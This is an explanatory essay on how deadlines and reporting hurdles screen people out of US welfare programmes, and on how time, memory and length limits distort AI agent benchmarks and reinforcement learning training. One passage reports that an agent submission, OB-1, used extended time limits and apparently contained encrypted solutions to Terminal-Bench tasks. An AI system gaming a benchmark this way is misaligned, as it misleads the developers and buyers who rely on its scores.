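Homonoff suggested to the American Economic Association either a one-month grace period in which benefits continue or giving everyone 30 days after the assigned interview. Holding every first interview on the first day of the month would raise the success rate by about five points, according to the study, but few offices would have the staff to do it.

### Arkansas: a rule that a third of people had not heard of

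In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring most adults in its expanded Medicaid programme to spend 80 hours a month on work or other approved activities. They had to report their hours or an exemption through an online portal, and the state ended coverage for people who did not meet the requirements for three months, according to KFF's *An Early Look at Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements in Arkansas*. *Pain But No Gain*, from CBPP, a think tank that opposes such requirements, reports that about 18,000 people, one in four of those subject to the rule, lost coverage in seven months. A federal judge halted the rule in March 2019.

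Very few people reported any work. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *One Month into Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirement* (2018) counts 445 people who reported enough hours in the first month and 2,395 who reported an exemption. Another 7,392, or 72%, reported nothing. Someone with only the state's records could easily have concluded that most of them weren't working.

A telephone survey by Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), published in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, found that more than 95% of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt, and found no significant change in employment, according to AJMC's *Study Finds No Change in Employment After Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements*. A summary by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, adds that a third of adults aged 30 to 49 with Medicaid or marketplace insurance had heard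 nothing about the policy, and that nearly half of the target group didn't know whether it applied to them. Only half were reporting online as required, mainly because the others found the process confusing or had no internet access, according to Medical Xpress (2019).

The 95% is a share of everyone the rule targeted, not of the people who lost coverage, but it roughly limits how many of those people could have broken the rule. If at most 5% of the target group broke the rule and 25% lost coverage, then rule-breakers were at most a fifth of those who lost it. The other four-fifths or more would have complied or should have been exempt. The true share could be lower, since the two percentages come from different sources and the survey relied on people's own answers, but it would have to be much lower before the rule looked like a good test of who was working.

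In practice, keeping coverage depended on knowing about the rule and being able to use the portal. People who hadn't finished high school were especially likely not to have heard of the rule. Some sick people also had to apply for an exemption as "medically frail" because the state hadn't already classed them that way. Both facts suggest that disadvantaged people lost coverage more often, though schooling is only an indirect measure of need.

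Supporters of the rule dispute parts of this account. FGA, an advocacy group, argues in *The Truth About Arkansas’ Medicaid Work Requirement Reporting Requirements* that enrollees received more than a million messages about the rule, had several ways to report, and needed to report only once if they were working. It adds that 92% of adults in the relevant age range own smartphones. The message count and the survey can both be accurate, since enrollees may not have read the messages. People who don't know about a requirement can't weigh the effort of reporting against their need for insurance, so the argument for ordeals doesn't apply to them.

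Paragon Health Institute (2025) defends work requirements differently, arguing that they don't harm a population's health, at least in the short run. If so, wrongly losing coverage does less harm than critics suppose, though insurance also protects people from medical bills. But the same people would still lose coverage wrongly. Nebraska's automatic check does more to prevent that, because it spares most members from having to report.

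### New applicants

The argument for ordeals holds up better for first-time applicants. In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Finkelstein and Notowidigdo ran an experiment with 30,000 elderly people who weren't on SNAP but probably qualified. They randomly assigned people to be told they were likely eligible, to get the same information plus help applying, or to get neither. Over nine months, 6% of those who got neither enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the information and 18% of those who also got help.

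The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help received lower benefits and were less sick than those who enrolled without either. The ordinary application process had therefore been keeping out people with less need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted. According to Deshpande and Li, Alatas and colleagues found a similar result in Indonesia, where making households apply in person for a welfare programme, instead of enrolling them automatically, mostly screened out those with higher incomes.

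The SNAP result is weaker support for hurdles than it first appears. Everyone in the experiment was probably eligible, so the process mostly kept out people entitled to a smaller benefit, not people who were ineligible. Of those offered help, 82% still didn't enrol. The experiment shows who responds to a letter or an offer of help, and the people who stayed away could be needier than those who responded. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo consider their results consistent with needier people having more trouble acting in their own interest.

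Deshpande and Li found the opposite pattern among applicants for federal disability benefits. They studied 118 closings of Social Security field offices, which help people apply but don't make the medical decisions. Because the government didn't choose at random which offices to close, they compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits by 16%. The average postal area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards each quarter, so about four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with about 55% of applications in the comparison areas.

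Applications fell by only 3% among the most severely disabled people, compared with 17% among people whom officials would approve straight away but whose condition might improve, and 34% among those who would win only on appeal. They fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and 5% among college graduates. The office closings seem to have selected for people who could manage a complicated application with less help. Crowding at the remaining offices explained 54% of the fall in applications, while longer drives explained only 4%.

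Deshpande and Li calculate that if people were simply weighing time against expected benefits, they would have to value their time at about $100 an hour. Applicants' earnings had averaged about $15,000 a year before they applied. More likely, the process imposed burdens other than time, or they weren't making the calculation that the theory of ordeals requires.

Whether the closings targeted the benefit badly also depends on who should receive it. Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, using the government's own standard of disability. If only the most severely disabled people deserve support, the closings would be a net gain, because most of those people applied anyway.

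A newer study, *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-Up and Targeting* (Hicks, 2025), found a milder pattern. It estimates that closures reduced local welfare caseloads by 11.5%, while the 1.6% fall in disability assistance was statistically insignificant. People in every health and education group left the welfare rolls, but the decline was somewhat larger among young and healthier people. The same kind of hurdle can evidently screen out different people in different programmes. A disability claim needs medical records and a detailed work history, so losing help with it may matter most to people with little schooling. A healthy young person on welfare may have other options and decide that the extra trouble isn't worth it.

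### Indiana: the same hurdle for applicants and recipients

An automated system in Indiana helps to explain the conflict because it affected new applicants and existing recipients at the same time. In 2007 the state hired IBM to replace local caseworkers with call centres and online forms for SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a small cash programme for poor families with children. Calls went unanswered, documents disappeared, and one missing document could lead to a refusal. One woman missed her recertification interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, and the system cut off her benefits even though she called to explain.

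IBM's system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties in three waves before officials stopped the rollout in January 2009. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared those counties with the rest, using welfare records for nearly 3 million people linked to their tax records. They left out the two most populous counties, which had never received the system and were too unlike the others. Until the rollout, enrolment had followed the same path in both groups. A year after the rollout, enrolment in the automated counties was 15% lower for SNAP, 24% lower for TANF and 4% lower for Medicaid than it would have been without the system.

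The new system screened out better-off applicants but needier existing recipients. New SNAP enrollees in the automated counties had incomes 8.9% lower than new enrollees would have had without the system, and were 6.7% more likely to have a disability in the household, because better-off applicants were the ones who gave up or failed. People who left SNAP also had lower incomes, by 7.9%, and higher rates of disability, by 5.1%, than those who would have left without the system. Results for TANF and Medicaid were similar but less precise.

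Wu and Meyer's explanation is that such hurdles remove both people with little need, who don't bother, and people with the greatest need, who can't cope. Many of the neediest are already enrolled, so they make up little of the group applying for the first time but much of the group facing recertification. In an invented example of how this could work, need is scored as 0, 1 or 2, and a hurdle removes 30% of people with low need, 10% with medium need and 30% with high need.

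| | Low need | Medium need | High need | Average need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants before the hurdle | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Applicants after it | 42 | 27 | 7 | 0.54 |
| Recipients before the hurdle | 10 | 30 | 60 | 1.50 |
| Recipients after it | 7 | 27 | 42 | 1.46 |

The selection differential for need is +0.04 among applicants and −0.04 among recipients, although the hurdle affects each type of person the same way in both groups. This fits the contrast between Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's applicants and San Francisco's recipients. It doesn't explain why Deshpande and Li found poor targeting among applicants too. The difficulty of a disability claim probably explains that result better.

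Programme-wide averages can be misleading. People who remained on SNAP in Indiana's automated counties were slightly needier than before on 12 of 13 measures, which makes the hurdle look successful. The state's overpayment rate also fell sharply relative to the national rate after 2008, so some of the people who disappeared from the rolls were probably ineligible. An official looking only at these figures would not have seen that poor and disabled people were losing benefits at recertification.

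Need also can't explain why some programmes lost so many more people than others. Among people who had been receiving all three benefits before the rollout, enrolment over the next three years fell by 11.5% in TANF and 4.2% in SNAP, but hardly at all in Medicaid. These were the same people, dealing with the same call centres. The most likely reason for the gap is that TANF required them to recertify every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid usually required them to recertify once a year.

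## Time and memory limits in tests of AI agents

Deadlines can screen out AI models as well as people. An *AI agent* is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run commands and edit files. To compare agents, developers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks graded by software. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that include speeding up a database query and fitting a statistical model.

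For each attempt, the testing software creates a *container*, an isolated workspace with its own files and programs. The *harness*, the software around the model, gives the model tools, enforces limits and collects its answers. When the agent finishes, a test program checks the work and records a pass or a fail. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a task to a "timed exam" because each task has limits on time, memory and processing power.

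If the agent uses too much memory, the system may kill the container mid-task. If it takes too long, the harness stops it, which is called a *timeout*. Terminal-Bench still grades whatever the agent has left behind, but Buchanan and colleagues found that only 11.8% of the timed-out attempts they graded passed. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data science benchmark, is stricter and records a timeout even if the agent has already produced a file to submit. Benchmarks have a good reason to count stopped attempts as failures, because excluding them would let an agent raise its score by stalling on tasks it found hard.

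The scores then influence which models people use. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes the public leaderboard as partly a guide to which agents are worth adopting. OpenAI warns that flawed tests can also distort research priorities and the case for a model's safety. Developers use similar limits during training, and those limits affect what a model learns.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench treat time as part of the task. In September 2025 they withdrew a submission from OpenBlock Labs that seemed to have taken first place, because the company had given its agent, OB-1, 30 minutes for every task when most tasks allowed five. OB-1 regained first place with the correct limits, but this is weak evidence that the extra time had made no difference, because the maintainers later reported that OB-1 had contained encrypted solutions to the tasks.

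### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processing power

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Gian Segato traced the discrepancy to how the two systems enforced resource limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but stopped any container that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overuse. An attempt with a short spike in memory use could therefore fail on Anthropic's system but continue on the leaderboard's, even though both followed the same recommendation.

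Segato then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Resource cap | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the range of chance |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

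Raising the memory cap to as much as three times the recommended amount saved many attempts from being killed but did not clearly improve the score, because most of those attempts were going to fail anyway. Raising it further reduced errors by another 1.6 percentage points and increased success by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt saved from an error had passed, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from attempts that the lower cap had held back without killing, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. Counting only killed containers would therefore underestimate the effect of the cap.

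The task bn-fit-modify, for example, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some AI models begin by installing a standard collection of data science software. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight cap the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch with the basic tools already available, which needs much less memory.

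A tight memory cap favors agents that write lean code over those that make good use of large software packages. Suppose one model writes everything from scratch and solves 60 of 100 tasks under either a tight or a loose cap. Another relies on large packages and solves 64 under the loose cap, but 10 of those solutions need more memory than the tight cap allows. Tightening the cap drops the second model's score to 54 and puts the first model ahead. Low memory use has become a criterion in practice, although the stated criterion is whether the agent can do the task.

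Segato's experiment tested one model at a time, so it doesn't show a reversal like this. Other Anthropic models also did better with more resources, but by different amounts, so the cap can widen or narrow the gap between two models. These results don't show how often it changes their order.

The effect was also smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and requests from open-source software projects. Segato ran 227 of its problems ten times each and found that quintupling the usual memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, so a memory cap rules out fewer ways of solving them.

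### Time limits

A time limit can turn a more thorough approach into a disadvantage. *JevSpawn* (2026) reports an example with the number puzzle 2048. Without a deadline, the average score rose from 315 when the agent had up to 36 rounds to 1,102 when it had up to 108. With a deadline of 300 seconds, 85% of the 108-round attempts ran out of time and scored zero, so the average was only 125. The longest attempt without a deadline took 623 seconds, so a limit of 660 seconds would not have cut off any of those attempts.

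Speed also depends on the equipment. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that downloads, slow servers and repeated requests use up time the agent needs to solve the problem. Running many attempts at once makes the delays worse, because the attempts share an internet connection. Relaxing both the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised success rates by 5 to 10 points. Anthropic has noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because its servers are busier at some hours, though it hasn't measured the effect. Developers can reserve machines for their own tests more easily than outside testers can.

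Anthropic, which released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, argues in the model's system card that tight time limits can hide real progress. The model scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the standard time limits, and 92.1% with four hours per task and corrections to the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3% under the same changes, so Claude's lead grew from about 14 points to 17. Because Anthropic changed the time limits and the tasks together, these figures can't show how much of either gain came from the extra time. The two models also used different harnesses.

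Timeouts are very common among failed attempts. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which uses longer tasks, 79% of unresolved attempts ended when the 90-minute limit expired with the agent still working. The deadline may not have caused all of these failures, since an agent that is stuck may also keep working until it is stopped. To separate the two cases, Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits on Terminal-Bench to as much as 32 times their original length. Agents solved more tasks, and few timeouts remained except among the small models. But every agent still left some tasks unsolved, and most of these remaining failures were unrelated to the time limit.

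A company that needs answers within minutes has good reason to test agents under a tight time limit. TML-Bench uses limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes because producing a quick first answer and improving it over time are different abilities. Reporting results at each limit makes speed part of the stated criterion, so a buyer can look at the results for the limit that fits the job.

Whether the agent knows its deadline also matters. Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in July 2026, gives agents their time limit. An agent without this information can't decide whether a slow method is worth the risk, much as people in Arkansas who hadn't heard of the reporting rule couldn't decide whether to comply.

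### Repairs that barely changed the ranking

The best evidence that benchmark rankings can survive such problems comes from a repair of Terminal-Bench. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) published version 2.1, which corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. Eight of those 28 had limits too tight for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match the grading, or depended on outside software and websites that had since changed.

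Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, gained the most. The ranking hardly changed. No agent moved more than three places, and the *Spearman correlation* between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.958.

This should reassure someone choosing between a strong agent and a weak one. It is less reassuring when the agents are ranked close together, because a difference of three places on the leaderboard can determine which product a company buys.

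The result is also weaker evidence about time and memory limits than it seems, because most of the improvement came from other repairs. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks, mainly because the old graders had rejected correct work. In three other tasks, the repair changed only the time or memory allowed. Their pass rates rose by 1.7, 3.3 and 11.7 points, which together add less than 0.2 points to the average score over all 89 tasks.

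The new limits were also modest. Buchanan and colleagues aimed to give the reference solution, a correct answer that comes with each task, at least 1.5 times the resources it needed. An agent whose method used more resources than the reference solution could still run out. This fits Segato's finding that moderate increases mostly prevent crashes, while much larger ones let agents solve more tasks. Ranking many agents under both tight and very loose memory caps, with everything else held constant, would settle the matter, but nobody has yet reported such an experiment.

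### Comparison with chance and the harness

An agent's score varies even if nothing about the test changes, because a model can take a different route each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this with 60,000 attempts at the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination of model, harness and randomness setting ten times. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning the model's randomness setting down to zero didn't remove the variation.

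| What changes | Difference in score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and processing caps on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from strictest to none | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Memory on SWE-bench, up to five times the usual amount | 1.54 points | Anthropic |
| Repairs to 28 Terminal-Bench tasks | Up to 12 points | Buchanan and colleagues |
| Nothing, in ten repeats on SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 points between best and worst | Bjarnason and colleagues |
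| The harness, with the same model on 50 tasks | 0 to 8 points | Vats and Golev |
| The harness, with the same OpenAI model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | About 20 to 30 points | Buchanan and colleagues |

Removing the caps changes scores by about as much as the widest gap between repeated runs. But averaging repeated runs reduces chance differences. Suppose two agents are equally good and each one's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, a typical figure in these experiments. In 95% of comparisons, their scores will be within about 4.2 points of each other if each agent runs once, and their averages will be within about 1.9 points if each runs five times. Terminal-Bench has far fewer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, so its scores probably vary more.

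Repeating a test doesn't reduce the effect of a memory cap in the same way. A model that installs large packages will hit the cap in most of its attempts, just as an applicant who replies slowly will keep missing a 48-hour deadline. Many testers don't average out even the chance differences. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) gave each model one attempt per task, with a limit of two hours and 250 steps, and describes single attempts as common practice because repeating them across dozens of models costs too much. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than three points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings.

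Estimates of the harness effect differ widely. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses and found that the same model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Most of these differences could have been due to chance. The harnesses differed much more in how many tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) they used. For each task solved, one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens as another.

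Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the standard harness for Terminal-Bench. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was about 30 points. When they multiplied the time limits by 32, the 20-point gap closed and the 30-point gap shrank to 5. Terminus-2 had lowered scores mostly by slowing the models, which then ran out of time on tasks they could have completed.

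### Limits that rarely bind

A time limit on a test is meant to stop a stuck program from occupying a machine forever. If the limit is long enough, it can do this without deciding many results. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, allows eight hours for every task. Following Segato's method, its maintainers ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they expected agents to need, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. The most advanced models now rarely or never run out of time.

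Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception and sometimes reached the eight-hour limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. It also exceeded the cap on the length of a single output. The maintainers could have tried a higher cap but didn't, so Sonnet 5's wordiness may have lowered its score even after the time limit became generous.

The longer limit also has drawbacks. A stuck agent can occupy a machine for 96 times as long as it could under the five-minute limit that most tasks had in 2025. An agent that takes seven hours also gets the same credit as one that takes ten minutes, so buyers who care about speed have to check speed separately.

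*CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write tools for finding bugs, makes a shorter time limit less unfair by stopping the clock during recorded waits for servers and maintenance pauses. Agents therefore don't lose working time because other people are using the same servers. Segato recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, setting that limit at three times the guaranteed amount prevented almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without clearly changing the score.

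Testers will need to repeat this calibration, because future models may work for longer or use heavier tools. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now give it a new major version number whenever they change the resources available to agents, and agents must rerun the affected tasks. This should prevent a score earned under generous limits from appearing beside scores earned under strict ones, as OB-1's briefly did.

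## Time limits in the training of AI systems

A time limit in training can change how a model behaves from then on, whereas one in a benchmark can make the model's score misleading but doesn't change the model.

Developers train many AI systems by *reinforcement learning*. The system attempts a task, a grader gives the result a numerical score called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that choices followed by above-average rewards become more likely. One complete attempt is called a *rollout*. After many thousands of rollouts, the system tends to do whatever earned reward, which may not be what its developers wanted.

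Suppose the training pipeline stops any rollout that runs over a time limit and gives it a reward of zero. Let R be the reward the rollout would have earned if it had finished, and T the time it needed. The developers want a high average reward, E[R], but training maximises

E[R × 1{T ≤ limit}]

where 1{T ≤ limit} equals 1 for a rollout that finishes in time and 0 for one that doesn't.

### A careful method and a hasty one

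Suppose a model can solve a type of problem in two ways. A careful method finishes in time in only 60% of rollouts and succeeds in 80% of those. A hasty method always finishes in time and succeeds in 55% of rollouts. If a success earns a reward of 1 and any other result earns 0, the careful method's average reward is 0.48 and the hasty method's is 0.55.

If the model starts by using each method half the time, its overall average is 0.515. Hasty rollouts beat that by 0.035 and careful ones fall short by the same amount. The algorithm therefore makes the hasty method more likely until the model has almost stopped using the careful one. Users who later run the model without a time limit will get a success rate of 55% instead of 80%.

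Training would favor the careful method if it finished in time in more than 69% of rollouts. The hasty method is the right one to learn if users will impose the same limit. A real model might also learn to carry out the careful method faster, but this example assumes it can't.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small language model to write programs for data science competitions. Some of these programs had to train a large model of their own and took far longer to run than others. On one text classification task, the language model settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods scored higher.

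Timeouts were one reason training favored fast programs, since slow programs often hit them. Yang and colleagues also blame the larger number of results that fast programs return. They estimate that if the model picks a kind of program with probability π and the program takes Δt to run, about πT/Δt results arrive in a training period of length T. If the model picks a one-minute program and a ten-minute program equally often, the faster one returns ten times as many results and has ten times the influence on training. This estimate fits a pipeline where a fixed share of the machines works on each kind of program. If each machine instead draws a new program whenever it finishes one, slow programs eventually come back as often as the model picks them, and the bias is mostly confined to the start of training.

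Their fix multiplies each result's influence by the time it took, which cancels the Δt. With this weighting, the model found slower but better methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. But its programs still tended to get faster as training went on. Weighting can't restore a reward lost to a timeout. The loss on this task was also small. The full method, which included other improvements, scored 0.663.

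### Mistaking the time limit for the end of the task

A time limit can also distort what a system learns when it doesn't set any reward to zero. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a *value estimate* for each situation, a prediction of the total reward still to come. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards a target

y = r + γv(s′)

where r is the reward just received, v(s′) is the estimate for the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the task has really ended, as when a robot falls over, there is nothing more to earn and the target is just r.

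*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common mistake of using the reward r alone as the learning target when a rollout ends only because it reached the time limit. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright and could stay up forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the true value of being upright is 100. If training stops each rollout after 300 steps, one update in 300 wrongly counts future reward as zero, and the estimate settles at about 75. With a 50-step limit, it settles at about 34. The algorithm therefore undervalues actions that keep the robot standing.

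The correction is to use y = r only when the task has really ended, and y = r + γv(s′) in every other case, including timeouts. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*. They tested it on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one, where each move carried a penalty of 1 and rollouts lasted three steps. The three-step limit made nearness a de facto criterion for the standard algorithm, which learned to head for whichever reward was closer, while the corrected algorithm learned to head for the 50.

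A simulated hopping robot trained with the corrected algorithm on rollouts of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. Training with a short limit can therefore still lead to good long-term behaviour, provided the algorithm treats the limit as an interruption. However, the correction relies on good estimates for the situations where rollouts stop, so training has to explore those situations enough.

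If the deadline is part of the task, the system's input should include the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues gave another version of the hopping robot this information, and it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining distance but falling over. That works well when the task ends at a fixed time, but badly when the robot has to keep walking. *Timely Machine* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The model receives its time limit in seconds and gets no reward after that. A successful attempt also earns a bonus that grows with the share of the time it used, which counteracts the pressure to rush.

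### Answers that run too long

Many pipelines that train language models don't keep value estimates, so they can't use this correction. A popular method called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) has the model respond to the same question several times and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a response that reaches the maximum length before giving a final answer normally counts as wrong.

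The maximum response length is usually set to save computing power. *PAEC* (2026) set it at 3,072 tokens for this reason, and about a tenth of responses exceeded it early in training. The paper acknowledges that the cap may create an "implicit selection pressure" against very long responses. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward of the same form but makes brevity a stated criterion. It deliberately gives a reward of 1 only to answers that are both correct and within a length limit, to make models concise.

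*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, first penalised truncated responses and found that this made training unstable. Sound reasoning could lose its reward just for being long, which made the reward a confusing signal of the reasoning's quality. The recipe then left truncated responses out of the update, which is called *overlong filtering* or masking. In the careful-and-hasty example, masking would give the careful method a success rate of 80% (48 of 60 finished rollouts), and training would favour it over the hasty one.

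DAPO also added a gradual penalty for long responses. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises steadily to 1 at 20,480 tokens. A correct answer normally earns 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. The model's score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose with each change the developers added.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30 |
| With overlong filtering | 36 |
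| With a change that encourages varied answers | 38 |
| With the gradual length penalty | 41 |
| With equal weight for every token | 42 |
| With questions dropped if all answers are right or all are wrong | 50 |

The two length changes account for 9 of the 20 points gained, but they might have added more or fewer points in a different order, and the competition has only 30 problems. The gradual penalty complicates the case against length limits, because it punishes long answers and the score still went up. However, a penalty that grows with length at least pushes the model consistently toward shorter answers, and many of the longest responses were gibberish or repetition anyway.

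Masking can hide how often a method fails to finish. A method that finishes once in a hundred attempts, but is always right when it does, looks perfect if the other 99 don't count. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains models to fix software, found that masking attempts that were cut off made the reward fall steadily until training collapsed. An earlier project, DeepSWE, had found that masking made training more stable. *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to its harder tasks and to its model having already learned from long worked examples. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, found that filtering out overlong answers helped on tasks needing short or medium answers but did little for long reasoning. Filtering at 20,000 tokens led to longer answers than training without a filter, while filtering at 8,000 led to shorter ones and removed more reasoning that was long but not necessarily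 bad.

Some pipelines mask truncated rollouts only partly. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains models on scientific software, stops tasks after 45 minutes and leaves truncated rollouts out of the update, but still counts their rewards in the group average. Suppose that four of eight rollouts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while two fail and two run out of time, all earning 0. The average is 0.5, so each success gains 0.5 and each failure loses 0.5, a net gain of 1 for the finished rollouts. If the average covered only the six finished rollouts, their gains and losses would cancel. Counting the truncated rollouts in the average therefore still pushes the model towards finishing on time, though less directly than a penalty would.

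### Dividing by length

Length can affect training even when no response hits the maximum. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces one such effect to GRPO's formula, which averages over the tokens in each response. Suppose two correct answers to the same question have 500 and 2,000 tokens. Training reinforces each token in the short answer four times as strongly as each token in the long one. If both answers are wrong, it penalises each token in the long one only a quarter as strongly. Training therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias.

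Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations they checked of another algorithm, PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every piece of text has the same length and dividing by length is harmless. If so, the division is an inherited default, much like the definition of inactivity in AvatarFleet's hiring software.

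Their fix is to divide by a constant instead. In their experiments, responses no longer kept growing after the reward levelled off, and wrong answers became substantially shorter with no loss of accuracy. The original formula may therefore have caused some of the growth in response length that developers had often taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason. DAPO addresses the same problem by weighting tokens equally, which added one point to its score.

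Favouring short answers can help or harm accuracy, depending on the question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that, among several answers to the same question, picking the one with the shortest reasoning instead of one at random raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 to 15.7 points. But on complex questions, *DARTS* (2026) found that correct answers tended to be longer than wrong ones, and that short answers often contained superficial errors or stopped too early. A single length limit that removes mostly wrong answers to easy questions can therefore remove mostly correct answers to hard ones.

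A generous token limit doesn't necessarily teach a model to save long responses for hard problems. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained models with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and found that responses grew to fill the space available, even on simple questions the models already answered perfectly.

### Keeping the first rollouts to finish

Developers have a strong reason to get rid of slow rollouts. In the training runs that *RollPacker* (2025) measured, three-quarters of responses had no more than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. All the processors had to wait for the longest response before the model could update, and producing responses took about 70% of the training time.

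One remedy is to start more rollouts than the update needs and abandon the last to finish. *StaleFlow* (2026) tested this with batches of 128 questions and 16 rollouts per question, adding either eight extra questions or one extra rollout per question. Both the average and the maximum length of the remaining responses fell noticeably. They fell more when the pipeline dropped the slowest eight questions than when it dropped one rollout per question, because rollouts for the same question tend to be all long or all short. Dropping whole questions can leave a hard question out of the update entirely. *StaleFlow* left the technique out of its main experiments because it changed response lengths so much.

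*TAILROLL* (2026) found that a cautious form of early stopping can be safe. This method stops a rollout only after at least three others for the same question have finished, so every question stays in the batch. On one mathematics test, models trained this way earned slightly more reward than a model trained without early stopping, though each setting had only one short run. Reward fell in another experiment, possibly because the pipeline stopped too many long rollouts that were still useful for training.

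Other pipelines use *asynchronous* training, in which some processors produce rollouts continuously while others update the model with whatever has arrived. Short rollouts arrive first and dominate the early updates. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes this bias, which its pipeline deals with partly by discarding some of the early short rollouts. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model could learn a false link between length and reward. Its pipeline produces several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, sorts them by length and draws one from each length group.

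Asynchronous training also produces *stale* rollouts, which come from an older version of the model. Too many of them can ruin a training run. In StaleFlow's experiments, training collapsed when rollouts could be up to ten versions old, but worked well with a limit of three. Pipelines therefore discard old rollouts. Long rollouts are more likely to be discarded, because the model keeps changing while they run.

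Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, examined whether filtering out the stalest rollouts removes harder problems. In a test with a fixed model, questions it answered less accurately tended to have staler rollouts, so the filter would remove more of the hard questions. Li and colleagues then trained models with several pipelines and compared the models' average accuracy on six sets of competition mathematics problems.

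| Pipeline | Reasoning only | Reasoning with a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for every rollout | 41.07% | 45.06% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.34% | 29.24% |
| Asynchronous, discards by age | 39.20% | 45.82% |
| Asynchronous, discards by corrected age | 41.29% | 47.91% |

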